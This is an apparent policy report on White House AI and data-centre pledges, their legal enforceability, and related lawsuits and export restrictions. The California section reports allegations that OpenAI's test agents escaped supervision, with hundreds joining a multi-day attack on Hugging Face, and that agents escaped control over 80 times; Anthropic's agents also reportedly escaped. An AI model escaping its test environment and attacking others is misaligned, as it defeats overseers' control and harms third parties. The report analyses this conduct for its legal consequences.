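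Something similar has happened at PJM, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. Its capacity price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, and Sherman reports that PJM's market monitor named data centre demand as the main reason. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* summarises an industry-commissioned analysis, which found that PJM's rules do not let it charge data centres for the extra cost they cause. The effect on households depends on who owns the power plants. Most utilities in Maryland and Pennsylvania own none and pass capacity costs straight on to customers, and household rates rose in a year by 18.4 per cent in Maryland and 17.5 per cent in Pennsylvania. Customers of Dominion Energy, which owns its plants, saw only minor effects.

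### Who sets electricity rates

State utility commissions, not the signatories, set most household rates. They usually do so in a rate case, a formal hearing where the utility proposes prices and consumer groups or large customers can object. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and transmission between states. A data centre can offer to pay more, but a regulated utility generally needs its commission's approval to charge a special rate.

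Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told Inside Climate News that utilities were not charging data centres the full cost of upgrades because they wanted to attract the centres and profit from the boom. Most data centres that build their own power plants still need a deal with a utility, because they want grid power when their plant fails. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, said that even a pledge with enforcement terms would not be workable because "hundreds of state and local decision makers" control the relevant choices.

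### What the five promises leave open

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) contains five promises. A signatory could keep all five as written and still leave costs with other customers.

Companies that signed the pledge promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation that their new demand requires, and to pay its full cost, using new or "otherwise additive" power plants. Restarting a closed nuclear plant, as will happen under Microsoft's contract at the former Three Mile Island, adds power. But the pledge does not define "additive", so a company could also count an old plant whose owner was only considering closing it. The pledge also sets no deadline. If a data centre opens in 2027 and its power plant in 2030, the company will compete with households for the existing supply for three years. A company could also buy enough solar power to match its yearly use and still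 rely on other plants every night.

Anthropic did not sign this pledge, but in February 2026 it promised to cover the price increases its demand causes where new supply is not yet running, according to Power Magazine. Among the signatories, xAI made an unusually specific promise. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, commits xAI to develop 1,200 MW as the main power source for its supercomputer near Memphis, and to do the same for every additional data centre.

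**Grid upgrades.** Companies will pay for all new delivery infrastructure "required to service their data centers", including "adequate network upgrade costs". The line from a data centre to the nearest substation clearly qualifies. But a stronger transmission line 100 kilometres away may also serve a growing suburb and a new factory, and the pledge does not specify how to divide its cost. In the example above, the company might pay $150 million a year and persuade the utility to treat the other $100 million as a general improvement. If the utility then charged that amount to its other customers, each household would pay $50 more a year.

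The stated purpose of this promise is to keep costs away from "the ordinary household", so a company could claim to have kept it even if shops and factories paid more.

**Paying for unused power.** This promise addresses the worst case in the table. Companies promise to pay for power and infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity, under separate rates that they "voluntarily negotiate" with utilities and states. However, a company could negotiate a very low rate. The promise also covers only what has been "brought online", which leaves out a half-built power plant for a cancelled data centre. Companies do change their plans. Power Magazine, citing Bloomberg, reports that Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1,200 to 2,000 MW, although Meta was in talks to take over the expansion site.

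The pledge also sets no minimum contract length. If the upgrades in the example take 30 years to pay off and the data centre signs a 15-year contract, other customers could owe $250 million a year for the remaining 15 years. Meta's contract with Entergy in Louisiana lasts 15 years, about half the expected life of the gas plants that Entergy is building to serve Meta's data centre.

Companies pledge to hire and train people near their data centres. This commitment has little to do with electricity bills, and a company could meet it by hiring a few security guards and funding a short course. The company could also accept local tax exemptions worth more than the wages it pays.

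**Backup power.** Companies pledge to make their backup generators available in shortages "whenever possible", but they do not promise to sell the power at cost. A company could charge the very high prices typical of a shortage, and the grid operator would pass the expense on to customers.

Several of the promises have two further gaps. First, these promises apply to new demand, so a company need not renegotiate the terms of a data centre it already runs. Second, many AI companies rent data centres, so the utility's customer may be the landlord rather than the AI company. Anthropic has acknowledged that it is still working out how to address the costs its workloads cause in rented buildings.

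The White House described the pledge in firmer terms than the companies had agreed to. Its fact sheet omits "adequate", "voluntarily" and "whenever possible". The *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) states that the companies "guarantee" that data centres will not increase household electricity costs. No company could guarantee that by itself, because prices depend on every buyer in the region. The proclamation declares the pledge to be national policy but sets no penalty for breaking it. Power Magazine found no provision for audits and no method for working out whether a company had covered its costs. Regulators could still use their authority over deceptive practices if a company made a misleading public statement.

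Londoño, then at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, praised the pledge for letting companies choose between new power generation, grid upgrades and negotiated rates, but the text lists all three as things every signatory will do.

### The July expansion

On 23 July 2026 Trump announced that utilities, data centre developers, electricity cooperatives and states had joined the pledge. This addressed a weakness, since utilities propose rates and states regulate them. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* lists American Electric Power, NextEra Energy, Duke Energy and Southern Company among the new signatories, along with a handful of Republican governors. The White House announced more than 200 additions, while *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak, 2026) reported nearly 200. By September, Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center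 buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) put the total at over 300.

The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* claims that the pledge now covers 80 per cent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and protects 263 million people when a data centre opens nearby, but it does not show how either figure was calculated. The second figure is about 77 per cent of the population, so both probably count all customers of the utilities that have signed. They cannot refer to the power that data centres use, which was 4 to 5 per cent of national demand in 2024.

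The 80 per cent figure therefore measures how many people the signatories serve. It does not mean that the pledge protects 80 per cent of bills from higher costs. A household whose utility signed may still pay a higher capacity price because of a data centre several states away. Sherman similarly tells residents who oppose local projects that blocking a data centre in one town does not protect that town's bills, because capacity auctions cover whole regions.

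Some of the new signatories described no change in their behaviour. The White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026) quotes a statement that the utility I&M was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking". Oklahoma Gas & Electric said its commitment was outlined in a rate it had already proposed for large users.

The same selection effect weakens the White House's examples of the relief it says the pledge is "already delivering". One is an Indiana utility's arrangements with Amazon and Alphabet, which should return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years. Power Magazine had reported in March that Indiana regulators had approved the Amazon agreement, then worth about $1 billion to customers. Another is Meta's promise to pay all the costs of connecting its Louisiana data centre, which is narrower than a promise to pay for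 the power plants that supply it.

### Binding rules for large users

States and utilities had started to write binding rules before the pledge. Many of these rules are large-load tariffs, which set regulated prices and conditions for very large electricity users. Power Magazine cites a database that listed 66 such tariffs and service rules in 34 states in November 2025, of which regulators had approved 36. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) concludes that the newest of these tariffs are the most powerful legal tool available to protect ratepayers from the cost of failed projects.

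| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's SB 6 (2025) | New users of 75 MW or more on the state's main grid | Fees for connection studies, proof of financial commitment, power cuts in grid emergencies | The state commission decides how to divide most costs |
| Oregon's POWER Act (2025) | Data centres and similar users above 20 MW | A separate class of rates based on the costs they cause; contracts of at least 10 years with minimum payments | Only customers of investor-owned utilities |
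| AEP Ohio's tariff (2025) | New data centres above 25 MW | Payment for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years | No control over regional capacity prices |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (2026 bill) | New contracts for data centres of 100 MW or more | Payment of the full extra cost of upgrades, with financial assurances in advance | States need only consider it |

Texas also requires a developer to disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Developers sometimes ask several utilities to serve one planned data centre, which makes future demand look larger than it is. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Big Tech Pledge Raises Fresh Questions About AEP's Data Center Tariff* (2026) warns that inflated forecasts were already raising other customers' costs. A minimum payment discourages speculative requests. After AEP Ohio introduced its tariff,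 developers reduced their requests from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. The pledge does not have this effect on developers who have not signed it.

Binding rules also have gaps, as the last column shows, and can take a long time to write. Texas passed SB 6 in June 2025, and Perkins Coie's *White House and leading AI companies commit ratepayer protection* (2026) describes a proposed Texas rule that remained open for public comment until April 2026.

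The pledge may help regulators write stronger rules. Perkins Coie expects commissions to use it as a benchmark when they divide costs, even for companies that did not sign. A signatory that opposed a tariff based on full cost would have to explain why it had agreed to those terms at the White House. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue that the pledge and the state tariffs form a workable framework, but that it is up to legislatures, commissions and governors to make it enforceable.

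#### Federal rules

State tariffs cannot change how PJM charges for capacity, because that is a federal matter. In June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders covered cost shifting but did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order did not settle who would pay for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

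In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation, finding the plan apparently discriminatory and an intrusion on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The same month, the Energy Department urged PJM to track whether each project was "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that PJM could charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The pledge's words "brought online" leave this gap open. Grid operators filed new proposals in November.

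#### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress considered turning part of the pledge into a federal standard. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went before a House committee in July, is much more precise than the pledge. It would make a large data centre pay "the full, incremental cost" of any upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data centre later stopped buying power. The utility would have to obtain financial assurances before starting work. But a company could stay below the threshold by building two separate 90 MW sites, and the standard would not address the effect of new demand on wholesale prices.

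The larger limitation is that no state would have to adopt the standard. Each state commission would have one year to begin considering it and two years to decide. A state that had already considered something comparable could skip the process. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way.

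The House passed the bill 417 to 3 in September. It then stalled in the Senate, where a motion to begin debate received 57 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless". Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, had proposed a mandatory alternative that would require data centres to finance the grid infrastructure they need, but a Republican senator objected.

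### Bills and rate cases so far

Two working papers estimate how much data centres have raised electricity prices. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one of them, by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. At the utilities they studied, the data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by an average of $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40. For a household that uses 10 MWh a year, that adds $17 to the annual bill. The pledge concentrates on households, although the increase per MWh was larger for industry.

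The other paper, from MIT, estimates that data centres raised US household electricity rates by 2.1 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the average price in July 2026, the same household would pay about $38 more a year. Both estimates are small next to the increases in Maryland and Pennsylvania, because they are national averages and regional differences are large. They are also small next to a forecast by the consultancy ICF, cited by Boak, that rising demand for electricity could increase monthly bills by 15 to 40 per cent by 2030.

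Data centres are only one cause of rising bills. An analysis commissioned by a utility trade group and summarised in Power Magazine found that household rates had roughly kept pace with inflation over five years. It attributed the steepest increases in California to spending on wildfires, and those in the Northeast to volatile wholesale prices. The trade group has a reason to play down price increases, but its analysis also reported the sharp rise in PJM.

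The pledge is too recent for any of these figures to show whether it works. Joseph Bowring, PJM's independent market monitor, told Inside Climate News in March that even if everyone carried out the pledge immediately, bills would not reflect it for at least about two years. PJM had already held the auctions that set prices until mid-2028.

Companies' conduct in rate cases is a quicker test. Several signatories say they already supported higher charges for data centres before March 2026. Amazon said it had accepted minimum charges and financial guarantees in rate cases in five states. Microsoft supported a Wisconsin tariff that would charge very large users the full cost of serving them. Google had developed a standard agreement with upfront collateral and guaranteed minimum payments.

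Ohio is a less favourable example. While regulators were considering AEP Ohio's tariff in 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported a rival settlement with easier terms for data centres. They could argue that the utility was asking for more than its real costs, or singling out one industry. Even a company that sincerely promises to pay its full cost can spend months disputing what that cost is. Since the pledge, Google and Microsoft have backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*. A better test of the pledge would compare what each signatory asked regulators for before and after March 2026.

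When Trump expanded the pledge in July, Boak reported that the original commitment had done little to comfort voters, who also worried about competing with technology companies for water and land. Two weeks earlier, Klaus and MacCarthy had argued that concerns about resources and quality of life, along with unease about AI itself, drove opposition to data centres more than electricity costs did. If they are right, much of the opposition would remain even if companies fully kept the pledge.

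## Who can act when a pledge or a law is broken

A White House pledge is not law, so anyone who wants to act against a company for breaking one must either show that the company also broke a law or rely on bad publicity. Publicity is the only method anyone is known to have used over a White House AI pledge. California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes close to a legal test because it attacks the company's public assurances about safety, but OpenAI made those assurances on its own, not as part of a White House pledge.

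### Proving that a pledge was deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC has followed since 1983, the agency has to prove three things:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were behaving reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

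The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the agency has already brought cases over unsupported claims about AI, including one against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The claim obviously mattered to customers because it was the reason to buy the product.

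A case based on a vague pledge is much harder to win. Courts usually dismiss general boasts as puffery, meaning claims that no reasonable buyer relies on. The FTC would have to prove that the 2026 accord's promise of "robust" controls meant something definite to the public.

Even when a company's promise is precise, its later claims of compliance are often easier to challenge than the promise itself. A company that misses a 31 December deadline to hire an auditor may have fully intended to meet it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never planned to hire one, or if it announced in February that an auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had not finished.

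Proving that a promise was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices, can also be difficult. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, a figure investigators could check. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, but the company could reply that people who use a chatbot to draft emails had never heard of the promise. A promise to keep customers' data secure would be easier to connect to their choices.

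Even a successful case may cost the company little at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed the agency's main shortcut for recovering consumers' money. The usual result is an order, often lasting 20 years, with fines for violating it. The order can make a promise legally binding, but it covers only that company's promise and comes only after the company has broken it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

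The FTC under Trump would also have to accuse a company of misleading the public with a promise that Trump had personally advertised.

### State consumer law

State attorneys general do not depend on the president, and every state has its own law against deceptive business practices. In 2024, Texas used its law against Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals. The state had a specific claim to dispute because the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy.

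Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, becoming the first state to sue the company. The complaint makes ten claims, including four of deceptive and unfair practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would put far more pressure on a chief executive than the embarrassment of a broken pledge.

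Private individuals can sometimes sue under these laws too. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, but the court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has less protection under the First Amendment. The ruling matters for AI pledges because they are also public statements about a company's conduct rather than a product's price or features. However, California voters narrowed the law in 2004, so a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property to sue.

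California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state does not have to show that the statement affected anyone's purchase. If a developer falsely announced that an auditor had approved its safeguards against biological weapons, as the accord requires, it could break this rule. The rule does not cover false statements about data centre electricity costs, because they are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

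### Investors and government contracts

Investors have a claim under federal securities law if a company deliberately or recklessly misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. General statements of good intentions rarely support such a claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived shareholders by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive then broke. The court reasoned that such a code is "inherently aspirational".

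Specific safety claims are riskier for a company. Massey Energy told investors that safety was its priority and published favourable injury rates. After an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued, a judge let the case proceed and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. A frontier developer that published false figures on how often its agents escaped supervision would face a similar risk. It could avoid that risk by publishing nothing, so the threat of investor lawsuits may discourage the openness that makes a pledge useful.

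A company faces a greater legal risk when it first sells shares to the public, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that errors, misalignment or security exploits in autonomous systems could have real-world consequences. Such warnings help protect the company from lawsuits.

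The accord could also give shareholders evidence against directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. The accord's signatories have promised to send safety reports to a board committee. If the directors ignored a report that the controls had failed, a shareholder could later use the report to argue that they knew about the danger.

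Government contracts could provide a stronger remedy. An agency could require every AI supplier to have an annual outside audit, and cancel the contract or claim damages if a supplier skipped it. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who exposed the fraud could receive a share of the money recovered. President Carter used federal contracts to back his wage and price standards, but neither AI safety pledge contains a term linking it to federal contracts.

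California obtained something similar from OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted to restructure and the state had authority over its charitable assets. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and stay in California. The state could bargain for these promises because OpenAI needed the state not to object to the restructuring. Presidents had no comparable decision to offer in return when they asked companies to sign the AI safety pledges.

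A pledge may also matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. BBB National Programs notes that courts often come to use voluntary standards as reference points. An injured person could therefore cite the accord to argue that a careful developer hires an outside auditor, perhaps even when suing Microsoft or Amazon, which did not sign. David Sacks, who advises Trump, has argued that existing security laws would punish companies for neglecting such problems. Safety advocates quoted by The News International reply that these laws apply only after harm has occurred.

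### Publicity

Google promised in 2023 to publish a report with each significant new model, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. Fortune reported this in April as an apparent breach of the White House commitments. Google published a short report later that month, but outside experts complained that it left out important details. Google had called the release experimental and said that documentation would follow, so the criticism may have affected only when the report came out.

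Publicity worked quickly in that case because anyone could see that the report was missing. Few outsiders would notice if a company never held the board committee meeting due by January 2027. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants the accord's auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, according to The News International. The agency would then learn about hidden failures, but it would still need legal power to punish them.

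Public opinion may also be less of a threat than it seems, because a company whose customers already distrust it has less reputation to lose by breaking a promise. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week before the signing, three quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### Enforcers and fines under the AI laws

The AI laws name public enforcers and set fines in advance. They leave little room for private lawsuits.

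| Law | Main enforcer | Maximum fine | Can private people sue for a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No, but employees can sue over retaliation for reporting dangers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The Act gives them no claim for damages |

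In Illinois, too, enforcement of SB 315 falls to the state.

Private individuals may still use other laws. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in the class action over the Hugging Face break-in also cited SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot escape liability by saying its agents acted autonomously. In Europe, a new directive on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries and some other losses, but businesses such as Hugging Face cannot use it.

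A fine of $1 million is very small for the companies these laws mainly target. The next table compares it with California's annual revenue threshold for a large developer, OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue, and the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent.

| Annual revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | Maximum fine under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | About 17 and a half hours | €15 million |
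| $13 billion (OpenAI) | About 40 minutes | About $390 million |
| $350 billion (Alphabet) | About 90 seconds | About $10.5 billion |

Suppose a company with $13 billion in annual revenue could release a model two months early by skipping a required risk assessment, raising its revenue in those months by 1 per cent. It would gain about $22 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. If a court counted each missing document or late report as a separate violation, it would still take more than 20 violations for the fines to exceed the gain.

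Besides leading to a fine, a lawsuit can expose internal documents and alarm customers. But a company that cares mainly about these consequences might respond to publicity even without a statute. The state laws probably influence the largest developers more through published promises that critics can check than through the threat of fines.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can formally demand information from a company and fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the European Union, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

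### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but does not cite SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that a particular customer believed a false statement. A practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks another statute, so Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law without suing under SB 53.

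Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Hundreds of them then took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that the company broke its internal policies.

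These allegations give the state a better deception case than the accord's wording would. "Constant oversight" is a claim about what the company was doing at the time, which could be checked against internal records. OpenAI could still argue that it described its safeguards honestly and that they failed.

The second ground is public nuisance, which does not require a misleading statement. A public nuisance substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a large number of people. Californian courts have applied the law to products as well as to local hazards such as polluted water. In 2017 an appeal court upheld much of a ruling that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing that it was dangerous.

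OpenAI's testing is a less familiar kind of nuisance. Lead paint was already in thousands of homes, whereas most of the people Bonta wants to protect have suffered no harm from OpenAI's agents. The complaint therefore stresses the risk of future attacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge accepted the argument, a state could act against unsafe AI development without waiting for a legislature to define what counts as unsafe.

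Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, says the state seeks damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and court orders instead. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

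Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could be much larger than those under SB 53. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. It is not yet clear how a court would count OpenAI's statements about its testing.

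The case also shows what legal powers of investigation can do. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, within about a day of the company signing the accord, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena does not guarantee full answers, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of replying with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state can ask a judge to order fuller disclosure, but the accord gives the White House task force no such power.

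### The European investigations

The European Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open one, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies.

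The investigation began with both companies voluntarily giving the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and used its legal powers to send formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

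Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so the main legal dispute is whether the Act's research exemption protects the companies. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

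Timing may also complicate the case. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The rules had applied for a year by then (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The companies could argue that the Commission should not fine them for conduct before its powers began, but any failure that continued into August would weaken that defence.

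### The security framework of June 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic cut the company off from much of its market without a finding that it had broken a pledge or an AI safety statute.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, promised a voluntary system. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies were then to design a framework that would let developers ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify for government review.

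Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. A restriction on foreigners alone can lead to a full withdrawal because an online service seldom knows its users' nationality, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

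A report from Amazon that someone had got round a model's safeguards apparently triggered the restrictions, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government had not set a public threshold for the models to meet. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as part of a volatile approach to frontier AI. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a connection with an earlier dispute, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

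#### Whether this is licensing

A licence is permission that a company must get before doing something. Conner (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the framework has become a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, also argues this, on the grounds that other developers could no longer treat the government's requests as optional once it had forced two models off the market.

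Later events support this argument. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that officials also began to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. When Conner wrote in October, the administration still had not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

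Several points count against calling this licensing. Section 3(c) of the order, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A White House official also said that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The export restrictions applied to two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. Other developers could still legally release a model without asking for a review, whereas a true licensing law would make it illegal to release one without permission.

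The administration may also lack the power to create such a system. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit would need authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block one without it. Export law provides some authority, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it a strained fit for Lutnick's order. The export rules control the release of technology that already exists, while the order restricted access to a model because of answers it might give in the future. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put the files of powerful models on the export control list, but Trump's officials rescinded it in 2025.

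Conner's description is more accurate about the pressure on companies than about their legal duties. Developers do not need a licence, but they have seen what can happen to a company that releases a model the government considers dangerous. The unpublished framework may frighten companies more than a published one would, because they cannot work out in advance how to avoid the same outcome.

A licensing statute could be fairer to companies than export controls are, because Congress could require published criteria, a deadline for each decision and an appeal to a court. A company that challenges an export order has fewer protections, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. The company could still sue on constitutional grounds or argue that the government had exceeded its powers, but its model might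 be obsolete before the court ruled.

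## What survives a change of president

The 2023 commitments are the only White House AI pledge to have gone through a change of president. The companies made them to Joe Biden. Donald Trump, who had promised to undo Biden's AI policy, returned to office in January 2025. He did not cancel the commitments, and only the companies could withdraw them.

A pledge can still fade if its text disappears, the officials who follow it leave, or the companies change their conduct. These changes happened to very different degrees for the 2023 commitments.

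### The 2023 commitments after January 2025

The text of the commitments survived the change of president intact. When a president leaves office, the National Archives freezes the White House website and moves it to a new address. The longer version of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is now on that archived site. Its terms for ending the promises do not depend on who is president.

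Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later said that he had "rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one". Biden's White House had said in July 2023 that an order and bipartisan legislation would follow the industry commitments. The legislation never came, but Biden signed Executive Order 14110 that October. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests.

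The binding rules ended before the voluntary pledges did. A company that had been legally required to report its test results then had only its 2023 promise to run the tests. This counts in favour of pledges, but only slightly if the new president ignores them.

Nobody in the federal government appears to have tracked the commitments after Biden left office. His White House never set up a body to check them, and the staff who negotiated them left with him. Model testing continued at the Commerce Department. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the department's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce has since run voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

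Outside testing survived the change from Biden to Trump better than, say, the promise to prioritise research on bias, because a permanent department backed it and the new administration wanted it for national security. Trump's officials had no such interest in research on bias, which they regarded as part of the problem with Biden's policy.

The companies' own conduct is the hardest of the three to judge. No signatory seems to have announced that it was withdrawing, but in March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. After TechCrunch reported the change, Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. Wang and colleagues had cited Anthropic's page on its promises as a model for other companies, so it was one of the better-documented signatories. Anthropic might never have explained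 the deletion if the Midas Project had not been comparing versions of the page.

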